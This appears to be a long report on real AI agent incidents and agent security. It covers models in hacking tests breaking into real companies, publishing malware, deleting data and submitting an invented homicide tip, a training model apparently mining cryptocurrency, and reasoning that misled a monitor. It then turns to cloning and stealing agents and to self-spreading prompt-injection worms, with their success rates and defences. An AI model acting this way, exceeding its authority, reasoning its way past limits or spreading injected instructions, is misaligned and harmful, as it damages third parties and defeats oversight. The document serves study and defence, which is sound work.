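The three investigators could not read all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. METR caught these agents making mistakes and adopting the viewpoint of the agents they were studying, and could not rule out that they had also lied. The main counts are probably about right, since they come largely from message records and searches that the investigators could test. The accounts of what individual agents were trying to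 do are less certain.

### Claude attacks real companies

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) appeared on 30 July, and the company's longer assessment in September added a fourth incident. All four happened in hacking exercises built by an outside partner, Irregular. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the internet open, so Claude could reach it without breaking through anything.

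In the first incident, the exercise's fictional company shared its name with a real company's website. When Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach the fictional target, it attacked the real company in four runs. It extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. The September assessment adds that it deleted records. In all four runs, the model recognised that the system was real and carried on.

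In the second incident, Claude Mythos 5 wrote a malicious software package and, after long efforts to open an account, published it on PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install software. Fifteen real systems installed the package in the hour or so it was available. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it later convinced itself that everything was simulated, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.

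In the third incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped once it concluded that the company was real. In the fourth, in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it failed to abort its task.

Anthropic first described the three incidents in its July report as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, since the models had received false information about where they were. It revised this view in September. When it reran the models from points in the original transcripts with altered evidence, Mythos 5 behaved much the same as the signs of a real environment became clearer, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way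 lets it continue. It also concedes that it should not have relied on what Claude said it believed. The research model's decision to stop also looks less reassuring, because it continued the attack in most of the reruns.

These reruns also cast doubt on monitoring that relies on a model's reasoning. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads that reasoning after the event, missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning convinced the monitor that the environment was simulated. Another, which blocks actions as they happen, caught such behaviour reliably. OpenAI's confidence in reading its models' reasoning may be justified for agents that write openly about cheating, but an agent that has convinced itself it is doing no harm will write reasoning that looks innocent.

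Whether Claude exceeded its authority is less obvious than in OpenAI's case, because its instructions put no systems off limits. But Anthropic had no right to permit an attack on another company's servers, so nobody involved in the exercise could have given Claude that authority.

### Cases outside the sealed tests

Some agents have misused internet access that they were meant to have. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in its own hacking tests, and on 4 August it reported that the model had taken unauthorised actions online. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol behaved similarly in the institute's tests, and that the models tried to trick people into adding malware to an open-source project.

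One case in Anthropic's report of 9 October 2026 involved a false police tip rather than hacking. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) recounts that Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page about an unsolved killing had a tip form. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description, and submitted the form. The police department said the tip was dated 18 July, was marked as spam and never reached investigators. The department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

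Claude's instructions forbade logging in, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not forbid submitting forms in general. A list of prohibitions will always miss something, but a person with the same list would probably have known not to invent evidence about a killing.

The October report also covers ordinary work inside the company. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) describes Claude working around websites' restrictions both in tests and in internal use. Bot Mutiny adds that Claude models exploited flaws on outside servers and accessed data that the sites charged for. *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* (Moon, 2026) reports that some of the websites belonged to governments. Anthropic has cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is satisfied that its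 monitoring works.

Meta and Google have also confirmed break-ins by their models. CNN reported in August 2026 that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Much less is public about these cases than about those at OpenAI and Anthropic.

ROME, a model from a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, diverted computing power during its training. PJ Media's *Cases of AI Agents 'Freeing Themselves' and Going Rogue* (2026), which draws on the team's technical report partly through another news site, describes a burst of security alerts from the training servers. The traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining, which uses computing power to earn digital money. The team first suspected an ordinary break-in, then found signs that the agent itself had opened a hidden connection to an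 outside computer. According to the technical report, no prompt included a request for mining or for such a connection. The news account does not explain how mining might have helped the model with its training task.

### The cases compared

The table leaves out Meta, Google and the British tests, for which too few details are public.

| Case | Attacker? | Authority the agent held | What it exceeded | Time until detection | What stopped it |
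|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | No | Attack one assigned program from a sandbox | Network isolation, test rules, other companies' systems | Hugging Face acted about two days after the first intrusion; OpenAI's alert came after eight | Many runs ended for unknown reasons; Hugging Face locked out the rest |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | No | Attack a fictional company | Entered a real company's systems | Anthropic found it on 24 July; the earliest of the first three incidents dates from April | No intervention during the runs |
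| Claude Mythos 5 | No | Attack a fictional company | Published malware and used a real company's credentials | PyPI removed the package after about an hour; Anthropic found the case on 24 July | PyPI stopped the package, but nobody stopped the run |
| Anthropic research model | No | Attack a fictional target | Entered a real company's application | Anthropic found it on 24 July | The model stopped |
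| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | No | Attack a fictional target | Entered outside systems | About seven months | No intervention during the run |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No | Perform sample tasks on web pages | Sent police an invented tip | About two months, including reporting | The tip ended up in spam |
| ROME | None found | Use servers for training tasks | Apparently mined cryptocurrency and opened an outside connection | Security alerts; delay unclear | Unclear |

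No attacker was directing any of these agents, so countermeasures that look for hostile instructions would have found nothing at the start. The agents' owners were also slow to notice. The two best-timed successes came from Hugging Face and PyPI, which were on the receiving end and limited the damage without knowing that the source was an AI company's test. The organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed the attacks on them.

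### Breaking in, breaking out and escaping

In October 2026, Sourbut distinguished between breaking in, breaking out, full escape and infiltration. Breaking in and breaking out have clearly happened, in the ordinary sense of the words.

OpenAI's agents and all four Claude models broke into other people's systems. Agents have less often broken out of environments meant to contain them. OpenAI's agents did, and ROME's outside connection is probably another example, although it is unclear what barrier ROME faced. Claude instead went through an opening that someone had left by mistake.

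None of these reports describes a full escape, in which the model itself runs on machines beyond its developer's control. The agents at Hugging Face sent commands to other companies' computers, but the models choosing those commands still ran at OpenAI, and the attack faded when their runs ended on 12 July. Anthropic states that Claude did not copy itself out in any of the first three incidents. Researchers have tested separately whether models can do so.

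Infiltration, meaning a lasting and hidden presence inside an organisation, is harder to judge. OpenAI's agents created administrator accounts on the package server on 26 June, and responders found the intrusion only on 5 July. On 19 July, agents running a different model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. This comes close to infiltration of OpenAI's own network, even if the agents were pursuing test scores and had no longer-term plan for their access. Switching off the first group of agents would not have been enough, because other agents could still use the key material left behind.

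### How often does this happen?

Case reports cannot establish how often agents attack real systems. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had attacked real organisations, or about one in 23,500. But most of those runs may never have given Claude a reason to attack. When Anthropic recreated such a situation in an exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted systems, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Before acting, these models stated that the environment was simulated, which it was, so the percentages may not apply to real systems either.

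The 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack are also hard to turn into a rate. They were a small fraction of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched, but they did not act independently. One agent's discovery brought in hundreds of others, so the attack is statistically closer to one event than to 700.

The break-ins at OpenAI and Anthropic also happened under unusual conditions, since the companies had told the agents to hack something and had removed the usual safeguards. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. The October report gives some reason for caution because it includes incidents from internal work and one with a model that was only filling in web pages, but these did far less harm.

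The known cases come mostly from companies that searched their own records. Anthropic's first search missed the January incident. Its second covered about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as serious as the four, which is reasonable evidence that such cases were rare in that collection. Few other organisations keep records on this scale or have published a search of them. Smaller cases tend to surface by chance. Furze's *Rogue AI* mentions one in which somebody else's AI assistant bumped an Australian gym-goer off a waiting list.

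## Copying someone else's agent without permission

The workshop's purchasing agent consists of files, and anyone who can read those files can copy them. Copying leaves the original in place, so the workshop may not notice. If the files include the payment key, the copy can spend the workshop's money. Unlike an agent that copies itself, the original may have worked as intended.

### One agent, two purchases

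Resending an intercepted purchase order is one form of what Jansen and Karygiannis called "copy and replay". The supplier can guard against this by numbering its orders and refusing any number it receives twice. But an outsider can also intercept and copy the whole agent. Numbering doesn't help then, because the copy can visit another supplier, compare prices and place a new order with a new number.

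A machine that hosts an agent can copy it without having to intercept it. Lam (2002), in *A Mobile Agent Clone Detection System Using General Transferable E-Cash*, gives the example of an agent that shops for the cheapest cake, with a spending limit of $100 that the shops don't know. If a shop copies the agent, the original and the copy may each order a cake, and the owner has to pay for both. The shop can also discover the limit by offering each new copy a lower price until one buys. This works even if the shop can't understand the agent's code.

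Cloning also lets a dishonest owner who regrets a purchase blame it on a clone. The shop can't refute this by examining the agent, because an unauthorised clone has the same code, state and identifier as the original. Some mobile-agent systems, such as Aglets, had a legitimate cloning function, but it gave each copy its own identifier. According to Jansen and Karygiannis, a platform cannot stop an agent from denying a transaction and can only keep good evidence. They suggested that agents might carry part of this evidence with them, signed by the hosts they had visited. It could prove that an agent with the owner's identifier made the purchase, but not that it was the original agent.

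### Supervising every step

One way to catch clones is to have a trusted third party monitor every agent continuously. Lam describes a scheme of this kind that Baek and colleagues proposed in 1998. The third party must issue a token before anyone can create, run, move or destroy an agent. These events have a fixed order, since an agent has to move before it can run on another machine. If a request arrives out of order, there must be a clone, and the third party stops it by refusing the token.

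The speed is an advantage, but every step requires an exchange of messages, and the third party learns everywhere the agent has been, which a business may not want to reveal. The scheme also misses some cloning. A shop can obtain one token to run the agent, run ten copies with it and send only one of them on, and the third party will see a single normal request.

### Treating a clone as a coin spent twice

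Lam and the thesis supervisor, Victor Wei, wanted to avoid the constant supervision. They borrowed a method from digital cash, which has a similar problem. A digital coin is a file, so its holder can copy it and spend it at two shops. Cryptographers had already designed coins that keep an honest spender anonymous but identify anyone who spends the same coin twice. In Lam and Wei's scheme, sending an agent to the next host takes the place of spending a coin.

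Each agent carries a "passport", a file that every host on its route must stamp. A central authority supplies the tokens for this. Each new agent gets one creation token, tied to its identifier and code. Hosts collect hosting tokens in advance and must use a new one for every agent they receive. Each hosting token contains the host's identity number, U, and a secret number, k. The authority checks the host's identity when it issues the token but signs it "blindly", without seeing the finished version, so it can't recognise the token later.

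When an agent moves, the two hosts do the following without contacting the authority:

1. The receiving host checks the agent's passport. It then takes an unused token and calculates a number x, the challenge, from the public part of that token.
2. The sending host calculates the answer r = kx + U (mod v), using the token with which it originally received the agent. Here v is a large prime number that everyone knows, and "mod v" means the remainder after division by v.
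3. The receiving host checks the answer and adds it to the passport, together with the public part of its own token.

Suppose v is 23 and a varnish supplier has the identity number 7 and the secret number 5. It sends the purchasing agent to another host, which issues the challenge 3. The supplier answers 5 × 3 + 7 = 22. Nobody can work out the supplier's identity from this answer, because there is one equation and two unknowns. Identity 1 with secret 7 would also give 22, as would identity 10 with secret 4. Every possible identity fits, each with a different secret.

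Now suppose that the supplier has kept a copy and sends it to a third host. This host uses a different token, so its challenge is different, say 10. The supplier has to answer from the same token as before, and 5 × 10 + 7 = 57, which leaves 11 after division by 23. Anyone who has both passports now has two equations:

3k + U = 22 (mod 23)

10k + U = 11 (mod 23)

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 7k = −11, which is the same as 12 (mod 23). The solution is k = 5, since 7 × 5 = 35 leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 23. Putting that into the first equation gives U = 22 − 15 = 7, the supplier's identity number. The answers lie on a straight line, and it takes two of them to determine the line because many lines pass through any single point.

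The supplier might try to protect itself by giving a false answer. To prevent this, each token also includes two signatures from the authority, S and T, which satisfy S^v = C^k · A and T^v = C^U · B. Any host can calculate A, B and C from the public part of the token. Along with r, the sending host has to supply R = S^x · T. (There is a small correction because r is only a remainder.) Raising R to the power v gives

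R^v = C^(kx + U) · A^x · B = C^r · A^x · B

The receiving host knows everything on the right-hand side, so it can check whether r fits the signed values of k and U without learning either of them. To use a false identity, a supplier would have to forge the authority's signature, which Lam argues is as hard as forging the digital coins the scheme is based on.

Comparing the passports of two agents with the same identifier and code reveals which host made the copy. The stamps match up to that host and differ after it. Because the host has answered two challenges from one token, the calculation above gives its identity. Lam also works through a case in which one host clones an agent and a later host clones the clone. Comparing different pairs of passports identifies both hosts.

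The passports also make it risky for an owner to fake a cloning. If the workshop sends out two copies of its own agent so that it can blame one of them for a purchase, its creation token has to answer two challenges, and the calculation then reveals the workshop's identity.

### What the passports miss

The scheme detects cloning only when someone compares two passports, and until then both copies can go on buying. Lam accepts this delay in exchange for not needing a supervisor. Deterrence therefore depends on the penalty. Lam says that the authorities can punish the culprit, but not how or who would do it. A supplier that can close down and register again under another name has little reason to fear punishment.

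Someone also has to obtain both copies to detect the cloning. With digital cash, this happens automatically because shops deposit the coins at the bank to get their money, so both duplicates end up there. Lam's scheme has no equivalent step because agents don't need to be cashed in. If one clone returns to the workshop and the other never reaches anyone who checks, nobody has both passports to compare.

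The most serious gap is that a host can make copies and send on only one of them, or none. Such a host gives at most one answer, so its identity stays hidden. For example, a shop can test the price limit on ten copies and send on only one, or let two copies order cakes from it and then delete one. Lam says such cases are "not considered as crimes", but these are two of the three dangers the thesis begins with, and Lam criticises Baek's scheme for missing the price test in much the same way. The passports therefore work best against a host that releases clones into the wider network.

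They can also accuse the wrong host. Lam assumes that an agent never visits the same host twice. If it does, that host can remove the round trip's stamps from the passport. The last host that cloned the agent during the round trip then escapes detection, and the calculation identifies a different host. Lam leaves this problem unsolved, though a false accusation seems worse than a missed clone in a scheme that relies on punishment.

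The passport also gets longer with every move and takes more work to check. Lam calls such digital-cash systems "notoriously complex" and had no plans to build one to test its performance, so there are no measurements from real networks.

Most of this complexity is there to keep honest hosts anonymous. Lam also offers a much simpler version for when the route can be public, which would probably have been enough for a furniture workshop buying varnish. Each host adds its name to a list that travels with the agent and signs the previous host's signature. If two clones turn up, the last host their lists have in common made the copy.

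### Making the agent itself the coin

Salama, Kouta and Abu-Rizka (2006), in *Mobile Agent as a digital coin*, made the agent itself the coin instead of giving it a coin to carry. They also wanted to prevent double spending at the moment of payment, rather than identify the culprit later.

In this design, a trusted third party creates a "coin agent" and calculates its hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the agent. The bank signs the hash. To pay, the customer sends the agent to the merchant, who recalculates the hash and compares it with the signed one. Before leaving the customer's device, the agent searches it for other copies of itself.

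A matching fingerprint shows that nobody has altered the coin, but an exact copy has the same fingerprint. Salama and colleagues discuss a customer who saves the device's entire memory, makes a payment and then restores the saved version, including the spent coin. Their first defence is a counter inside the agent that goes up every second. After a restoration, the counter is behind real time, and the merchant can see the discrepancy. They concede that the customer could change the counter. Their second defence is a smart card that the customer cannot edit. It stores the serial numbers of unspent coins and deletes each one after payment.

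That concession matters more than the rest of the design. The counter and the search for copies both run on a device that a cheating customer controls, so the hostile platform problem remains. They also may not catch a second copy running on another device, since its counter would be correct. The protection comes from the card because it is the only part the customer can't copy.

In Lam's thesis, the authority's signature on the creation token covers the agent's identifier and code, which ties the coin to the agent, although Salama and colleagues say that Lam and Wei's scheme has no such tie. The two proposals differ more in when they act. Lam and Wei's scheme lets the copy travel and tries to identify whoever made it, while the 2006 design tries to stop the second payment but needs special hardware to do so.

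### Stealing an agent from its owner's computer

Most of today's agents stay on one machine, so a thief has to get access to that machine to copy them. Criminals already had a suitable tool in infostealers, malicious programs that search an infected computer for passwords, login data and cryptocurrency wallets and send them to the attacker.

In February 2026 Hudson Rock, a company that tracks infostealers, reported that an infostealer had taken the files of an OpenClaw agent. OpenClaw is a popular AI assistant that people run on their own computers. The malware collected files with certain extensions and folders with certain names, and had no component designed for OpenClaw. Hudson Rock's technology chief, Alon Gal, told The Hacker News (2026) that it was probably a variant of Vidar, an off-the-shelf infostealer in use since 2018.

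The stolen configuration file contained a token for the agent's gateway, the program through which its owner communicates with it. The thief could use this token to pose as the owner's software when sending requests, but could connect to the agent itself only if the owner had left it reachable from the internet. Another file contained the private key of the owner's device. Hudson Rock says a thief could use this key to sign messages as that device and possibly get past checks that admit only known devices, which might give access to encrypted logs and connected cloud services.

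The malware also took the agent's instructions and memory. One file, called "soul", contained an instruction to be "bold with internal actions" such as reading and organising. Hudson Rock therefore expects that the memory files held private messages, calendar entries and daily notes about the owner's life.

These files are almost the whole agent. The thief doesn't have the language model but can usually rent the same one. With the instructions, memory and keys, he could set up a second assistant that knows what the first one knew and can identify itself in the same way. Hudson Rock, which documented the theft, doesn't report that anyone did this. Its warning of a "total compromise" of the owner's digital identity comes from its own AI system's assessment of what could happen.

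Hudson Rock also predicted that criminals would soon write components specifically for agents, and within months they did. *New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials* (Coker, 2026) describes Aoki, an infostealer that the security company Symantec analysed. Early versions ignored AI files, but newer ones take keys and tokens for Claude, Codex, Cursor, Gemini and other coding assistants. A thief can use them to act as the developer and reach the code repositories and cloud services connected to the account. Gen Digital, another security company, found AI agent data turning up in the target list of another infostealer "almost every day".

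Symantec concludes that criminals now value AI credentials as highly as payment cards, but that is a lot to infer from what one family of malware collects. IntelFusions' *AWS keys top the secrets infostealers steal, Wiz finds* (2026) cites Wiz, a security company, as finding that keys for AI platforms make up only about 5% of the stolen secrets, while keys for Amazon's cloud service make up 46%. However, these percentages are based on the number of keys, not their value, and agents may well hold Amazon keys too.

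Some thieves only want free use of an expensive model. *Anthropic Warning* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes malware that takes over logged-in Claude sessions and uses up the victims' paid allowances.

### Keys that are harder to carry away

The thief often doesn't need a password for any of this. After a user logs in, the service issues a session token so that the user doesn't have to log in again with each request. IntelFusions explains that an attacker who copies that token and loads it elsewhere skips the login, including any code sent to the user's phone. *Infostealer Logs Expose Replayable AI Tokens That Can Bypass MFA* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes the same weakness in tokens and keys for AI services. This is another copy-and-replay attack, but the attacker takes the token from a computer's disk instead of intercepting an agent in transit.

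Short-lived credentials limit how long the copy is useful. If the purchasing agent's token expires after an hour, it is worthless to anyone who buys it from the thief the next day. But software often renews such tokens automatically with a second secret that lasts much longer. If that secret is stored alongside the token, the malware will probably take both, and the short expiry gives little protection.

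Binding a credential to one machine deals with the copying more directly. The machine keeps a private key in a security chip, which can sign with the key but will not release it. For each session or request, the service sends a fresh number that the chip must sign. A thief who copies every file on the disk still cannot sign the number from his own computer. OpenClaw had a private key for the device but stored it in an ordinary file, so the malware copied it along with everything else. The hardware protects the owner by keeping the key in place, much as the smart card in the 2006 proposal would have protected the coin.

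Machine-bound keys stop a thief from running a working copy of the agent on another computer. This is useful because the workshop can disconnect its own server but not the thief's. The keys don't help if the attacker stays on the workshop's computer, because malware there can use the chip to sign anything. They also don't help against a poisoned web page, because the real agent then makes the payment from the right machine.

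Central supervision has also become easier since Baek proposed it. An agent that uses a hosted model already contacts the provider at every step, and its payments pass through a bank. Either company could notice the same key being used from two places at once and block it immediately, instead of looking for a culprit later. The loss of privacy that troubled Lam remains, but most owners of such agents have already accepted it by sending the provider everything the agent reads.

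The workshop can replace a stolen key within minutes of discovering the theft, but it can't do the same with the agent's memory. A supplier who has bought the memory files may know the most the workshop will pay for varnish without having to test prices on ten copies of the agent.

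## Agents that multiply inside a network

A thief who clones an agent has to start each copy himself, but the number of agents involved in an incident can also grow without further human work. An agent may start child agents, which start children of their own. Or a message may get every agent that reads it to pass it on, so that more and more existing agents act on it. The main risk from child agents is that they use up computing resources and money, while a self-copying message can make agents with many different owners work for an attacker.

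### Two children each

*D'Agents* (Gray, Kotz and colleagues, 1998), which describes a mobile-agent system built at Dartmouth College, gives the example of an agent that starts two children on separate machines. Each new agent then does the same. If the original agent is generation 0, generation n has 2^n agents, so generation 10 has 1,024 and generation 20 has 1,048,576. If none of them finishes, a total of 2^21 − 1, or 2,097,151, agents are running by generation 20.

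Suppose this happens on a network of 1,000 machines, with the agents evenly spread. A new generation appears every minute, and each agent uses a thousandth of one machine's processor. After ten minutes every machine hosts about two agents, which use 0.2% of its capacity. After eighteen minutes the machines still have nearly half their processor capacity free, but a minute later the agents need more than the machines have.

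On a network of two million machines, each machine would host only about one small, well-behaved agent after twenty minutes, and none would be close to overloaded. Together, though, the agents could already overwhelm whatever they share, such as a supplier's website that they all query or the account that pays for them. Gray and colleagues therefore treat protecting a group of machines as a separate problem from protecting each one. Limiting what an agent may use on one machine does not protect the group, and neither does limiting each agent to two children, since no agent in the example exceeds that.

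Banning child agents altogether would also block useful ones. The Dartmouth system's document search, for example, sent one child to each collection of reports so that large intermediate results did not have to cross the network. Gray and colleagues wanted an agent and its children to run out of resources eventually, wherever they were in the network. An allowance shared by the whole family can achieve this. The researchers considered this fairly straightforward if one organisation runs all the machines and much harder if many organisations do.

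By 1998, two worms had already disrupted computers by multiplying, though neither had been instructed to destroy anything. *Mobile Objects and Agents (MOA)* (Milojicic, LaForge and Chauhan, 1998) counts worms, programs that clone themselves and spread across machines, among the first mobile software. John Shoch and Jon Hupp of the research centre Xerox PARC wrote worms to do useful work on idle computers, and in 1982 they described one that had run out of control and crashed machines around the building. The Morris worm of 1988 checked whether a computer already had a copy, but sometimes installed another even when it found one. Copies piled up until the machines were too slow to use.

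### The reproduction number

A self-copying message needs no right to start new agents, only agents that read and write. Its growth depends on the reproduction number, R, a measure borrowed from the study of epidemics. R is the average number of agents that each affected agent goes on to affect:

R = contacts × chance of success

If each affected agent contacts ten others and the message succeeds with 20% of them, each affects two more on average, so R is 2. The number of newly affected agents then doubles with each generation. A filter that cuts the chance of success to 8% brings R down to 0.8, and the outbreak dies out. In that case, 100 initially affected agents affect 80 more, those affect 64, and so on, until about 500 have been affected in all.

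A defence that fails 8% of the time would protect a single agent poorly, because an attacker could keep trying, but it can still stop an attack from spreading widely through a network. Malicious messages may also spread between models that resist most attacks, if each model has enough contacts.

The formula must count every contact an agent makes while it is affected. If the filter above gives R = 0.8 when owners clean their agents after a week, R rises to 1.6 when they take two weeks, because each agent then makes twenty contacts instead of ten. The formula also assumes that agents have similar numbers of contacts, that all are equally easy to persuade, that the message always arrives intact, and that none of the contacts is already affected. The last assumption stops being true as an outbreak spreads through a network. R is also an average, so even when it is 2, there is about an 11% chance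 (0.8 multiplied by itself ten times) that the first agent persuades none of its ten contacts.

### Copying by the software

Three studies from 2024 showed that malicious content could spread from one AI agent to another. Morris II, by Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, targeted AI email assistants that looked up stored messages when writing new ones. A poisoned email could enter the store, be retrieved in a later search and spread through the assistant's reply. Prompt Infection, by Lee and Tiwari, passed malicious instructions directly between language models working as a team. Agent Smith, by Gu and colleagues, used images and was by far the largest study, simulating up to a million agents. The number of affected agents grew exponentially from a single doctored image.

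*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) points out that these attacks relied on memory systems that stored incoming text and images unchanged. These systems did much of the copying, and no agent had to adopt a new goal. The paper also describes attacks that force a model to repeat a string of characters, which spreads well but leaves the agent unable to do anything else. In a 2025 study by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, malicious instructions spread among a few cooperating agents in a simulated chemical plant, though these agents had very few tools.

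The early attacks also tended to fade. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) note in *AgentWorm* that the email attack stops once the assistant's searches no longer return the poisoned message. Many of today's agents can edit their instruction files, where such a message can be stored more permanently.

### A message that survives a restart

OpenClaw, a personal assistant agent, loads its instruction files at the start of every session. Zhang and colleagues tested whether an attacker could send an agent a message that it would copy into one of these files. The agent would then read the message as part of its instructions after each restart, carry out the attacker's task and pass the message on in shared chats. They ran the real OpenClaw software on an isolated network with simulated chat channels.

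The experiment consisted of 2,250 trials with five models. A trial counted as a success only if the agent saved the message, carried out the task in it after a restart and then passed the message on. The overall success rate was 63%, ranging from 40% for Kimi K2.5 to 84% for Minimax M2.5. Attacks through a third-party extension succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 55% for a direct chat message and 51% for a web page.

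The researchers also followed 90 chains of infection for up to five steps. Chains that used extensions lasted 4.8 steps on average, because each agent installed an identical file. Chains of chat messages averaged 3.0 steps. Each model reworded the text slightly, so the instructions became vaguer and sounded less authoritative. In a separate test of 90 infected agents, none had removed the message after five restarts.

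Zhang and colleagues estimated R by assuming that each agent contacts five others per round of interaction, which gives 2.0 for Kimi and 4.2 for Minimax. They then projected an outbreak among 40,000 OpenClaw agents. The infection would settle at 95% to 97% of the population if owners cleaned 5% of the infected agents per round, and at 37% to 58% if they cleaned half.

This outbreak is only a projection. The five contacts are an assumption, and the success rates come from tests in which an infected agent could make three attempts, each with up to eight exchanges. On the first attempt, the message succeeded against Kimi only 22% of the time, which would put R at 1.1 per round. With one contact per round and half of the infected agents cleaned, the outbreak dies out in the researchers' model. The projection shows which quantities matter, but it is little help in estimating how many real agents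 would be affected.

### Stopping the task without stopping the spread

OpenClaw's owners can restrict which commands an agent may run. In the tests, this stopped all of the attacker's tasks, so the overall success rate fell to zero. But 75% of the agents still saved the message and 70% still passed it on, compared with 79% and 76% without the restriction. At five contacts per round, the 70% rate gives an R of about 3.5. A company that watched only for harmful commands would not detect its agents infecting others.

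A sandbox worked much better. It confined the agents' tools to a temporary environment, and the system discarded any changes to the instruction files when the session ended. The message could not survive a restart, and all three measures fell to zero. However, a sandbox like this also discards legitimate changes that an agent makes to its instructions.

Few owners seem to use this protection. Zhang and colleagues examined 82 readable OpenClaw configuration files published on GitHub. None enabled the sandbox, and only three restricted commands. Published files may be less carefully secured than private ones, though, and many were templates or backups. Only 14 of the files the researchers collected came from active deployments.

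Hermes Agent, a platform developed separately from OpenClaw, has the same weakness. It scans extensions for suspicious code and loads their full instructions only when the agent needs them. The scanner blocked the original extensions every time, but after the researchers adapted the attack, 57% of trials succeeded, compared with 91% for the extension attack on OpenClaw with the same model. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes a worm that spreads between different agent platforms through saved files, without any user action. The paper proposes a defence against saved text that later re-enters an agent's instructions, a problem that checking each incoming message does not fully solve.

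### Persuasion and its limits

Papadopoulos and colleagues studied "mind viruses", their term for ideas or goals that get an agent to pass them on through ordinary conversation. An AI model drafted the messages, and the researchers repeatedly selected and varied the ones that spread best.

In one set-up, six agents worked on a shared programming project. One carried a message and could only write to the others. A message about whale conservation spread easily. In one run with Claude Haiku 4.5, the agents began writing software to translate whale sounds and planned to contact whale researchers, but had no email with which to do so. A message calling for AI to dominate humans spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Some of the agents that adopted this message discussed "purging" those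 that had not.

Most of this spread came directly from the first agent. When that agent could reach only one other, which then had to convince the rest, the message usually got no further. The researchers therefore also tested chains of up to ten steps. At each step, an affected agent was paired with a new one, and they could exchange messages for up to ten turns each. The software then erased the conversation, so only what the new agent had saved in its files could influence the next step.

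Each message in these chains carried instructions to copy it and to take one of four other actions: advertise a cryptocurrency, secretly mark a user's code, delete files, or run an installation program from an unknown source. All four messages spread at a fairly steady rate. A new agent infected the next one 55% of the time if it had saved the message in the file it always loads at the start. The rate was only 17% if it had saved the message elsewhere, mostly because it overlooked the message or ignored the instruction to spread it. A message that succeeds with probability p spreads if each agent meets more than 1/p others, so two meetings per agent would be enough in the first case and about six would be needed in the second.

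Messages that promoted an ideology often became milder as each agent retold them in its own words. One message began as an argument for American dominance and ended as a concern for the stability of the computers the agents ran on. The milder version spread as well as the original. An attacker can therefore lose control of a message's content while it keeps spreading, and counting infected agents overstates how many still carry the attacker's goal.

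Agents without tasks or a defined role were the easiest to infect. Agents with work to do spread the message less, mainly because they kept working on their tasks and neglected to pass it on. Susceptibility also varied by model, and more capable models were not always safer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread any of the action messages, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was very resistant, but GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

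### Why one warning worked better than another

The simplest defence in *Mind Viruses* was a short paragraph in the agent's instructions. It warned that some messages try to spread themselves, and that a request to do something and pass it on is a sign of such a message. Agents with this warning were almost completely immune. Some persuaded the infected agent to delete the message from its files. The researchers then spent 15 rounds developing more than 150 new messages to defeat the warning on Claude Haiku 4.5, but none got past the first agent it reached.

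Zhang and colleagues had much less success with written rules. General advice to be careful reduced their attack's success rate from 65% to 55%. The strictest rules, which forbade agents to change their own files on outsiders' instructions, reduced it to 37%. With five contacts per round, R would still be about 1.9.

The difference may lie in what the rules describe. The successful warning describes self-copying, the one feature that is hard to disguise in a message that must be passed on to spread. The OpenClaw rules concern outsiders and files, and a message saved in an agent's instruction file looks as though the owner put it there. Zhang and colleagues found that models often gave the rule and the saved message equal authority, then followed whichever was more specific. But the two teams also used different models and routes of attack, and neither tried the successful warning against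 the OpenClaw attack. A warning takes almost no effort to add and is worth including. For an owner who can have only one, the sandbox is the safer choice because its protection doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

Neither defence would necessarily stop bad habits from spreading without any instruction to copy them, as the cheating did in Vaid's networks.

### From test networks to real ones

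Test networks are usually quieter than real ones. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that other messages would compete for an agent's attention in a busy channel, that people might notice a strange request, and that some services would shorten or filter the text. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested some of these obstacles by building a copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Their method for developing messages no longer worked there. Agents trusted posts less than direct messages, unrelated posts diluted the effect, and any reposts were too weak to infect other agents. They achieved moderate spread only on Gemini 3 Flash, with a program that overwrote an agent's instruction file once the agent ran it.

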